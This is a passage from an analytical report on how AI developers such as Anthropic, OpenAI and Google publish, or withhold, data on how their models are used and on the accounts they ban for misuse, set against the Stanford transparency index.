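| Summarise | A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short description. | "Draft clinical letters and patient summaries" |
| Audit | Another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information. | Removed if the description names the hospital |

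The list of numbers is called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. Clio groups them with k-means, a standard method. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and *μ* is the centre of its group, the method looks for the *k* centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖². It assigns every conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups barely change. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands. Every conversation must go into a group, so an unusual request may end up in a group that fits it badly.

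Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. In a sample of a million from October 2024, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at over 10% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues mention a smaller Microsoft study from earlier that year, which sorted 80,000 conversations with the company's search assistant, Bing Copilot, into 25 categories.

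To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful topics. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since the same family of models both wrote and sorted the test sets. But staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate check of 183 groups, they found that about 3% of the conversations didn't belong.

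Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the method costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a million would cost roughly $490. Expense is therefore not a plausible reason for a large developer to publish no categories of use.

Privacy is a better reason for caution. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and the team found none in the final descriptions. A language model also made these judgements, though it had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a later paper by outside researchers on extracting private information from systems of this kind. The risk is greatest for small groups and detailed descriptions, which is a good argument for publishing only broad categories.

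Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic also write that a developer faces competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when release would be in the public interest, because rivals could learn about its users. They add that publishing Claude's most common uses could harm Anthropic commercially.

Anthropic's 2024 Clio results covered only the free and Pro versions of its app. The company also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but restricted those results to authorised staff. Clio did not support analysis by geography at the time. Less than a year later, Anthropic was publishing figures for more than 150 countries, so a company's published results from one year are a poor guide to what it could find out about usage.

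### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic now uses these methods for a recurring series, the Anthropic Economic Index. The company sorts conversations into its own groups and also matches them to tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The series began in early 2025 with data from the chat app, Claude.ai. That September, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added country figures and a chapter on the API.

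| Edition | Period studied | Material |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 1 million of each |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million of each |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Samples taken every day, and a survey of about 9,700 users linked to their usage |

The API chapter comes closest to showing how Claude is used inside other companies' products. Each record is one prompt and Claude's answer. In August 2025, 44% of API records involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, mostly programming, compared with 36% of conversations on Claude.ai. Office and administrative work made up another 10% of API records. Education accounted for about 4%, compared with 12% on Claude.ai. In 77% of API records, customers handed over a task instead of working through it with the model,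 which is consistent with software calling Claude automatically.

In later editions, Anthropic (2026) put the share of office and administrative work at 13% in November 2025 and reported that correcting software errors alone accounted for one in ten API records. Anthropic (2026) then found that the shares of two kinds of automated work had at least doubled by February: sales outreach, and financial trading and market monitoring. A financial regulator might want to know about the second increase, but the figures don't show which firms are involved or whether Claude's suggestions lead to trades.

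For countries, Anthropic uses a ratio:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

A value of 1 means that people in a country use Claude.ai as much as its population would predict. Appel and colleagues found values of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The United States had the largest share of total use, at 21.6%. Because the formula contains only shares, a country's value can fall even when its use doubles, if use grows faster elsewhere.

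Location data can also mislead. Utah had the second-highest use per person in the United States, after Washington, DC, but Appel and colleagues disclosed in a note that a notable fraction of its activity might come from coordinated abuse. They concluded that this did not drive their results. Someone who saw only the state totals might have concluded that Utah's businesses were unusually eager to use AI.

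The latest edition is from June 2026, and Anthropic last updated the series' data page that month. In that edition, Anthropic (2026) classified what people get from a conversation, such as an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). It also tracked use by the hour and found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. The edition does not include the number of conversations Claude has in a day.

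Anthropic can also study a single profession. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, the company examined 207,049 sessions for a study of research use in November 2026 and found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions. It could presumably study doctors or teachers the same way, at least in its own app.

### OpenAI's studies of consumers and businesses

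OpenAI has published its consumer and business figures separately. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers the consumer plans. It reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year.

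ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week come to about 78 billion a month, or 80 billion to one significant figure. The Stanford index has a question that calls for a number in this form for each main distribution channel, and OpenAI left it blank. The ChatGPT total doesn't strictly answer the question, which covers one flagship model, because ChatGPT runs on several. But since OpenAI can count and sort messages across the whole product, it could almost certainly do so for one model.

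OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) combines usage data from the company's business customers with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. OpenAI states that automated systems classified the messages and that no employee reviewed individual customers' data. The company had more than 1 million business customers and 7 million workplace seats, or user licences. Weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, had grown about eightfold in a year.

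OpenAI also reports the most common API uses in three sectors: in-app assistants and search for technology companies, coding for professional services firms, and customer support for financial firms. Customer service and content generation together make up about 20% of API activity. More than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens, and nearly 200 of them had passed 1 trillion. These thresholds imply a combined total of at least roughly 290 trillion tokens (200 × 1 trillion plus 8,800 × 10 billion), but OpenAI doesn't give an upper limit or the period over which the organisations processed the tokens.

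heise's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* is a critical review from a German technology site. Its main complaint is that OpenAI gives large multiples without the starting values. The reviewer also points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose the size or origin of the surveyed companies, or whether all of them used its products, and concludes that the figures amount to little more than advertising. That is slightly too harsh, since the counts of seats and customers are real information. The complaint about multiples is fair, though, and the missing values make some of the figures hard to reconcile.

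OpenAI reports that messages grew eightfold, that the average worker sent 30% more of them, and that Enterprise seats grew ninefold. The number of workers sending messages must therefore have grown about sixfold (8 / 1.3 = 6.2), which is less than the growth in seats. Many of the new seats may be idle, or the figures may refer to different dates or groups of customers. The number of paying business customers grew by a global average of 143%, to 2.4 times the earlier number, while the median sector grew more than sixfold. OpenAI may be using two definitions of a customer, but readers can't check that without the counts.

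OpenAI had left the Stanford report's questions on geographic statistics, business customers and the consumer/enterprise split blank, but it clearly has some of these numbers. It published a map of monthly business messages that leaves out countries with fewer than 10,000, so it must have counted the messages in each country. It chose to publish these country figures as growth rates and as colours on the map, whose key runs only from "Lowest" to "Highest". OpenAI also plotted each sector's message volume on a chart.

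In August 2026 OpenAI published a 69-page follow-up report on companies' use of ChatGPT, with data up to March 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, the report describes growing use across job functions and levels of seniority, with the most senior employees sending the fewest messages per user. Companies whose workers used ChatGPT more did not have significantly higher revenue per employee once the researchers controlled for other factors. But the revenue figures dated from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so they can't be used to judge whether ChatGPT helped. Forlini criticises OpenAI for not examining the financial return.

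She also found a graph in which business customers' total output tokens barely rose from about October to December 2025. OpenAI published its first enterprise report that quarter, under the heading "Enterprise AI usage is accelerating and deepening". The graph and the heading can both be accurate, because the report mostly compared one year with the next and counted messages instead of output tokens. But a reader in December 2025 had no way of knowing that output tokens had almost stopped growing.

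Three of the successor paper's five authors are OpenAI employees, and the other two are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. The paper discloses the payment in a footnote and includes results that are unflattering to the company. But the academics' university affiliations are weak evidence of independence, since OpenAI both paid them and supplied the data.

### How the studies compare with the index's questions

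The next table compares four of these studies on six topics from the Stanford index. "Yes" means the study gives a usable answer for the customers it covers, even if the index's scorers might have wanted it in another form. For categories of use, percentages count as a full answer.

| Topic | Clio (2024) | Anthropic Economic Index (2025–26) | *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) | *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) |
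|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | Absent | Absent | Yes, for consumer plans | Mostly growth rates |
| Categories of use | Yes | Yes, for Claude.ai and the direct API | Yes | Partly: rankings for three sectors |
| Countries | Absent; compares languages | Shares, for Claude.ai | Growth rates by income level | Growth rates and an unnumbered map |
| Customers' sectors | Absent | Absent; classifies tasks by occupation | Absent; studies users' occupations | Growth rates |
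| Consumer/enterprise split | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Named applications | Absent | Absent | Absent | A few chosen examples |

Anthropic publishes more detail on categories and countries of use, while OpenAI publishes more on the amount of use. Anthropic could also report the total number of conversations it samples from, and OpenAI could publish the percentages behind its rankings of API uses.

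None of the four studies gives the split between consumer and business use, although developers could work it out from billing records. Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, so its sample sizes don't reflect how much each channel is used. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the Claude.ai conversations and 46% of the API records. The combined share must lie between those figures, but readers can't calculate it without knowing the relative volume of the two channels.

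OpenAI describes the applications of six customers, including the bank BBVA and the software company Intercom. Intercom uses OpenAI's technology for a telephone agent that resolves 53% of calls without a human. Like Google's list of customer uses, these examples don't show which products account for most of the use.

### What usage logs leave out

In samples this large, random error is a much smaller problem than traffic that never enters the sample. For the American share of Claude.ai use, the 95% margin of error is only 1.96 × √(0.216 × 0.784 / 1,000,000), or 0.08 percentage points.

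Some usage data is missing from these studies because of agreements with customers. Tamkin and colleagues left out all business customers and organisations with "zero retention" agreements. Appel and colleagues drew their API sample from customers who made up roughly half of Anthropic's direct API usage. They put the share of computing tasks in August 2025 at 44%, but depending on the other half of the requests, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. It is probably much closer to 44% than to either extreme, though the sample is not enough to confirm this.

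How much a developer can learn about usage depends on the wording of its contracts. IBM's terms prevent it from seeing usage on its own platform, whereas OpenAI's terms allowed automated systems to classify business customers' messages and produce totals.

API records can also show the task without showing the product it is part of. For example, they could show many requests for clinical letters from one software company's account, but not normally the hospitals or patients behind them. The requests come from the software company's servers, so their internet addresses often don't reveal where the users are. That makes country figures much harder to produce for an API than for a chat app.

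Software updates can also change the number of records. Anthropic explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, splits work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. An update that made the agent split its work more finely would increase apparent use even if programmers requested no more work. Claude Code also makes up a large part of the sampled API traffic, so the API figures don't describe only products that other companies have built.

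Task labels are a poor guide to who the users are. In the June 2026 survey, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. A count of "medical" tasks could likewise miss a nurse who asks for help with a staff rota and include a worried patient.

These studies don't cover use through other companies' clouds. Anthropic defines its first-party API as traffic routed directly through Anthropic, so a hospital supplier that uses Claude through a cloud platform doesn't appear in the API figures. None of the studies adds the cloud platforms' own records. Clio also can't analyze conversations with models run from downloaded weights, because those conversations never reach the developer.

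Even complete logs would record only what people typed and what the model answered. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't show what users do afterwards or establish their intentions with certainty. It also misses rare but serious events because it identifies patterns across many conversations. For its country analysis, Anthropic removed any request group with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, so in a sample of a million conversations, a use that makes up less than one in 2,000 can't appear as its own group, even if it is dangerous.

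Developers can fill part of this gap by asking their customers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which query logs could not have revealed. Companies that agree to talk may be unusually happy with the product, and 58 are too few for reliable percentages. But the study weakens the excuse that a developer can't know what its customers do because the logs don't show it.

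### How far outsiders can check the results

Anthropic releases data with its reports in a public repository, *EconomicIndex* (2025). The repository contains files on groups of conversations from March 2025, and later releases include task shares for Claude.ai and the API. Economists can use these files to recalculate the country index, test whether it follows national income, or compare tasks across editions. But people outside the company can't check whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly or draw a new sample, because Anthropic keeps the conversations private. OpenAI's December 2025 report offers much less to work with, since it gives growth rates without the starting values needed to recalculate them.

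Published usage figures depend partly on which model classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues reported that "automation", in which people hand over tasks to Claude, had risen to 49% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 and overtaken more collaborative use for the first time. When they ran an older version of Claude on the same conversations, the figure was 45%, which outsiders know only because Anthropic disclosed it. The next edition of the report put automation at 45% in November, with collaborative use ahead again. Most of the rise since January may well be real, but changing the classifier can produce a four-point difference.

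Results also depend on when a company samples its data. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the week that Anthropic sampled. Daily sampling, which Anthropic introduced for the June edition, reduces this problem. Companies can still choose which results to publish, or switch between users, messages and tokens when one measure looks better than another.

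Outsiders could judge the studies better if they chose some of the questions. In a 2026 Anthropic pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies for the company's analysis tool and received aggregate results. The groups could ask about subjects Anthropic had not chosen, but they could not audit the classifications because the company still controlled the data and the tool. Other developers could offer the same access without handing over private conversations.

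## What is published about policy enforcement and misuse

A developer may not know which hospitals use its model, but it almost certainly knows which accounts it has closed, because it needs a record of each ban to keep the customer out. If it enforces its rules on services it runs but publishes no count of closed accounts, it is almost certainly withholding one. This does not apply to models that people download, because the developer has no accounts to close.

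A developer can publish its rules, its process for enforcing them, and counts of the violations it finds or the actions it takes. The 2025 Stanford index has separate indicators for each.

### Rules, process and counts in the 2025 index

All thirteen companies earned the two points for stating who may use their models and for what. On the other three indicators in the acceptable use policy subdomain, they together earned 19 of 39 points. The table shows the four companies whose results on all three indicators are certain.

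| Company | Enforcement process | Enforcement frequency | Regional differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Point: monitoring, then limits on access or a ban | Point: 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals, 1,000 bans overturned | Point |
| IBM | Point: self-reporting and suspension | 0: does not publish statistics | Point |
| OpenAI | 0: one line on refusing image requests | 0: left blank | Point |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |

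Meta scored 40% on the subdomain, which is accounted for by the two points that every company earned, so it got zero on the other three. The subdomain scores that Wan and colleagues report don't show which of those three points the other nine companies earned. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and Writer each earned two of the three, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI each earned one. Most of them probably missed the point for frequency, because it is the only one of the three that normally requires numbers.

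The scorers required little detail about the enforcement process. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for saying that its staff will "implement detections and monitoring" and that it may slow, suspend or end a user's access. Only reserving the right to close accounts would not have been enough, but this passage goes only slightly further.

IBM answered in one sentence, which mentioned customers reporting their own high-risk activity and suspension after one or more violations. The scorers' comment, published by Stanford CRFM, was "Some description of enforcement". IBM doesn't log what customers type on its platform, so it probably learns of most violations from customers or outsiders. The count it declined to publish may therefore be small, and would be a poor measure of how often people misuse its models.

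### OpenAI's answers in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's 2024 answer on policy enforcement came from its GPT-4 system card, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban a user who repeatedly triggered its automated classifiers. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material. OpenAI also investigated unusual API traffic to find new kinds of abuse, so the process covered business customers as well as ChatGPT users.

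The scorers marked the 2025 answer, with its one line about image requests, as "No substantive response". That seems right, because a refusal stops one request but doesn't show what happens to someone who keeps trying.

OpenAI still described its enforcement, however. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* contains a better answer under a different question, about protecting OpenAI's own products from attack. There the company wrote that it monitors live for high-risk requests, such as those about hacking or biological threats, and that this can lead to action against the account. It cited the GPT-4 system card elsewhere in the report, so its staff had access to the older document.

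OpenAI also described its process in a report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services. OpenAI wrote that it closes accounts for the worst violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, and can stop a user from sharing conversations or disable a link already shared. OpenAI therefore lost the point more because it gave a poor answer than because public information disappeared. But someone who reads only o3's documentation will learn much less about enforcement than a reader of the GPT-4 system card did.

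Even a good description of a process doesn't show that it works. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form from the account of a supposed 13-year-old in Ireland. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the group says it sent 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT and received one reply in two weeks, which didn't identify the report it was about. The test concerned the chatbot's answers rather than users' conduct, and OpenAI may have acted on reports without replying. Outsiders can test a reporting form this way, but not how reliably the company detects abusive accounts.

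### Published bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The latest are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a web page it updated in July.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
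| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Child-safety reports | 613 pieces of content | 5,005 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |

The child-safety reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them to the police.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives child-safety figures but no worldwide count of bans or appeals. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces a year earlier. OpenAI warns that it may file several reports about the same user or image, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders.

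Both companies also publish enforcement data for the European Union. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company's 2025 spreadsheets break down its actions by type of violation, detection method and penalty. A company that can count its actions by reason in 27 countries could presumably count its bans everywhere else, so the missing worldwide figure is being withheld.

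These disclosures cover different groups of users, and few of them say anything separately about customers who build products on an API.

| Disclosure | Users covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans and appeals | Apparently both consumer and commercial accounts, with no split |
| Anthropic's child-safety reports | Anthropic's own services, so not Claude on another company's cloud |
| OpenAI's child-safety reports | OpenAI's "platforms", with no split between ChatGPT and the API |
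| Anthropic's EU report | Some features of the Claude.ai app |
| OpenAI's EU report | ChatGPT and its search function, custom GPTs, the video tool Sora 1 and a developer forum, but not the API |

Google publishes EU enforcement reports too. The one for early 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini app.

The API matters because many people can use it through one account. If a developer bans the company behind the discharge-letter tool, the count rises by one, even if a hundred hospitals lose access. If one doctor misuses the tool, the developer may see only a problem with the software company's account.

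### What a rising count means

Anthropic banned more than 16 times as many accounts in early 2026 as in early 2025. This doesn't mean that misuse grew 16-fold. The number of bans depends on four quantities:

bans = *N* × [*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

Here *N* is the number of accounts, *m* the share that break the rules, *d* the share of those that the company catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it bans by mistake. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts. If 2% break the rules and it catches half of them without making any mistakes, it bans 1 million. If only 1% break the rules but it catches 90% of them and wrongly bans one innocent account in a thousand, it bans 999,000. The published counts would be nearly the same, although the first case has twice as many accounts breaking the rules and the second includes 99,000 innocent accounts banned by mistake.

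Anthropic publishes none of these four quantities. Its number of users probably grew over the year, but the public can't tell by how much, or what share of the increase in bans that growth explains.

The definition may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) described bans only as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic also listed violations of its consumer terms, commercial terms and policy on which countries it serves. Someone who opens an account from an unsupported country has broken a rule but may not have done anything harmful with the model. Such accounts could make up a small part or most of the 11.4 million. Anthropic presumably records why it closes each account, so it could publish the total for each reason. The index's sample answer includes such a breakdown, but the scorers gave Anthropic the point without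 one.

Appeals provide limited evidence about how many bans were mistaken. Assuming Anthropic decides appeals correctly, 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans (0.4%) were wrong if every unappealed ban was justified. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total is about 1.2 million. The true number is probably nearer the lower figure, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, although some innocent users will have opened an account elsewhere instead. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to nearly 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them.

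The child-safety figures allow a slightly better test of whether new detection methods explain the growth. In early 2025 Anthropic used only hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. It later added classifiers that can recognise new material. In the first half of 2026, classifiers accounted for 2,018 reports and hash-matching for 12,614, so the classifiers explain only a small part of the increase from 613. The rest must come mostly from more uploads or wider use of hash-matching across Anthropic's products, along with any effect of switching from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

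The choice of unit can make a large difference to how much reporting appears to have grown. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarises an article from the news site Ars Technica, OpenAI made 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024. A year later, the number of reports had grown 79-fold but the number of pieces only 23-fold.

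In its EU data, OpenAI counts two actions when it hides an item and also closes the account that posted it. It also files warnings under suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access.

### The comparison with social media

Wan and colleagues cite Meta's regular report on its social media platforms as an example of the statistics that inspired the enforcement indicators, but Meta earned no points on enforcement for its AI model, Llama. Meta can clearly compile such statistics, but much of Llama's use is on other people's machines, where Meta has no enforcement data to collect.

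Platforms' reports are easier to interpret because they often include some of the missing quantities. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes an EU report in which TikTok gave both its number of users and its number of removals, 112 million. Automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. If both percentages apply to all the removals, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. TikTok assessed its own accuracy, but readers can at least work out the scale of removals and errors, which they can't do from Anthropic's totals.

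Platform users also win more of their appeals than Anthropic's users do. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge* reports European Commission figures showing that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. Anthropic's lower rate of 10.6% doesn't show that it is more accurate, because most of the platforms' decisions may concern single posts, which are often harder to judge under the rules than an account created for spam. EU law also lets users take disputes with platforms to an outside body.

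The AI companies' figures also lack an outside check on how much misuse goes undetected. Social media posts are mostly public, so researchers can sample them and estimate how much the platform has missed. Chatbot conversations are private, so only the developer can make that estimate. It could have classifiers and reviewers look for violations in a random sample of conversations, including those its usual systems had not flagged. If one conversation in 10,000 broke a particular rule, a sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The sample would leave out customers whose data the developer has agreed not to keep, but publishing the estimate alongside the number of bans would show whether enforcement was keeping up with misuse.

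### Threat reports

Developers also publish case studies of serious misuse, known as threat reports. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, or about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included scams, hacking, covert influence campaigns, and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people or put pressure on other countries.

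OpenAI has since published more cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write and translate posts for Rybar, a network of Russian origin. In the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one influence operation used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate social media logins. Most of these cases concern ChatGPT accounts, though the February report also covers related API access, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*.

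By January 2026, Anthropic had listed three of its own reports. Two covered misuse in general, and the third described an espionage campaign in which AI directed much of the hacking. Anthropic published another report in September 2026, which included the Mali surveillance case. These reports cover misuse of Claude generally, not only in the consumer app.

Threat reports show what kinds of misuse occur, which a ban count can't do, but they don't reliably show how common each kind is. One reason is that a "network" may have a handful of accounts or thousands. Another is that discovery depends partly on luck and on other companies. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026), and might not have found it on its own.

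The Stanford index's indicator on misuse incidents requires a reporting policy, so these reports earn no credit under it. Anthropic got 0 despite its published cases because it had no stated policy on when it discloses them. OpenAI left the answer blank. IBM earned the point without describing any incident. Under its policy, executives decide which incidents are serious enough to count, and disclosure "may be made" if a security specialist recommends it. A policy can stop a company from publishing only the cases that make it look good, but IBM's leaves so much to the company's own judgement that it hardly does this.

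### Reasons to keep enforcement data secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything they know about misuse. One is that a detailed account of how a company caught one group could help others avoid detection. In the full version of its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI says that some persistent groups appeared to have changed their behaviour to hide their activity. Anthropic made a related argument to the Stanford team about security breaches, saying that disclosure points attackers to weak spots and takes up staff time because worried customers all want to know whether they were affected.

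This argument applies to methods and individual cases much more than to totals. A scammer who reads that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts learns nothing about which behaviour triggers a ban. Narrow categories carry more risk. If a company reported no bans for one kind of fraud, criminals might infer that the company wasn't looking for it. Broad categories, such as fraud, hacking and unsupported countries, would avoid most of this danger.

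Secrecy can also help offenders. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI linked it to a group that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. Withholding those details would have protected Anthropic's methods, but OpenAI would have known less about the group.

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations or the names of banned users, some of whom are innocent. A worldwide total would not identify anyone, but a count of one in a small country might. OpenAI could report rare kinds of violation in ranges, as it already does for national security requests for user data. US law allows companies to report those requests only in ranges, and OpenAI gave its figure for late 2025 as 0–249.

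Ongoing investigations justify delaying disclosure. If a company announces that it has found a criminal network, the members may destroy evidence or move to another service before the police act. OpenAI waited until July 2026 to describe the Cambodian operation, which it had disrupted earlier in the year. A half-yearly total doesn't reveal any particular investigation, and Anthropic published its figures for January to June within about three weeks of the end of June.

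Reputation is probably a more common reason for silence. A company that reports millions of bans seems to have a bigger problem than one that reports nothing, even if it is only better at finding abuse. This gives each company a reason to wait for the others, but it doesn't justify giving the public less information. If all the large developers had to publish the same totals on the same date, none would look worse merely for disclosing them.

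## Figures given to investors, regulators and courts

Companies that did not answer the Stanford team's questions about use have sometimes disclosed similar figures elsewhere. A company that wants investors has to persuade them that customers use its products. EU law requires some online services to publish how many users they have, and a judge can order a company to hand over its records. These figures are good evidence of what a company can count.

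### What companies tell investors

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives investors figures for Gemini on its earnings calls. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that customers were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute through the API for Google's own models, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. By the third quarter of 2026 the rate was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month, almost three times the total that Google had given the Stanford team for all its products and APIs in 2025.

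The next table sets Pichai's figures from February 2026 against the index's questions.

| Topic | What Pichai told investors | What the index calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | API tokens per minute | Queries per month on each of the top five channels |
| Users of the developer's own products | 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app | Monthly users of each of the top five products |
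| Enterprise users | More than 120,000 businesses, including Airbus and Honeywell | The five largest |
| Government use | One customer, the US Department of Transportation | The five largest contracts |
| External products | A few customers that make software, such as Salesforce and Shopify | The top five, and the measure behind the ranking |

Google can also count use by model. Pichai said Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro since its launch, so the company could have given the Stanford team a figure for its flagship alone. It can sort its direct customers by industry too. Pichai said Gemini's customers include 95% of the top 20 companies that sell software as an online service, and over 80% of the top 100. To produce those figures, Google must have compared its customer list with a ranking of software companies, and it could presumably do the same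 for banks or hospital groups.

But Google doesn't necessarily know what happens inside its customers' products. One customer Pichai named, OpenEvidence, makes an AI search tool for doctors. Google can tell how many tokens OpenEvidence uses, but it can't tell from that number how many doctors use the tool or what they do with the answers. Google can learn more when it runs the customer's product itself. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, it counted over five billion interactions between Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, and the customers of companies such as Wendy's and Kroger.

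The figures are less useful for judging how concentrated usage is. Nearly 350 customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December 2025, which is roughly 35 trillion or more in total. At 10 billion tokens a minute, the API would have handled about 450 trillion that month. If both figures cover the same traffic, these customers accounted for at least about 8% of it, but their share could be 20% or 90%. A competition regulator would need to know how much the largest customers used.

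Revenue is a poor substitute for usage figures. API traffic grew more than fourfold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Google Cloud's revenue roughly doubled, to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud sells many products besides Gemini, and the cost of running Gemini fell by 78% during 2025, which could allow Google to lower prices.

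Other companies have released totals at times of their choosing. Microsoft told investors in July 2025 that its AI platform, Foundry, had processed over 500 trillion tokens in a year. Foundry offers models from several developers, including OpenAI, so the total can't be assigned to any one of them, but it confirms that a cloud platform keeps counts that a developer may lack. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, the same number Meta gave the Stanford team.

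OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform, but it gave usage figures to programmers it wanted to attract. At its developer conference in October 2025, Sam Altman said the API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute for 4 million developers. That same year, the company did not answer the index's question about the amount of usage.

### The reported count of Gemini requests

Google has given investors token counts rather than the query counts requested in the index, but a press report suggests that it counts queries too. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini API requests more than double in five months*, citing the news site The Information, reports that requests rose from about 35 billion in March to about 85 billion in August. The year must be 2025, because the article links the rise to the release of Gemini 2.5 that spring and mentions the upcoming earnings call on 4 February.

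This is almost exactly the figure that the index calls for on one distribution channel. Rounded to one significant figure, the answer for August would have been 80 or 90 billion. The count seems to cover every Gemini model that customers reach through the API, not only the flagship, and it excludes the Gemini app. Google told the Stanford team that its range of products made a single metric difficult, but if the report is right, Google had a count in the index's unit for at least one of its main channels.

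The figures are second-hand, so some caution is warranted. The same article reported that Gemini Enterprise had eight million subscribers in 1,500 companies. Soon afterwards, Pichai gave a similar number of subscribers but more than 2,800 companies. One company count may have been older than the other.

Readers can roughly estimate the average length of a request from the request and token counts. At 7 billion tokens a minute, the rate Alphabet gave for the third quarter of 2025, the API would have handled about 312 trillion tokens in a 31-day month. Divided among 85 billion requests, that is about 3,700 tokens each. The two counts may not cover exactly the same traffic, so the real average could be quite different. Google could calculate it precisely, and publishing it would make it much easier to compare channels reported in different units.

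### Anthropic's prospectus

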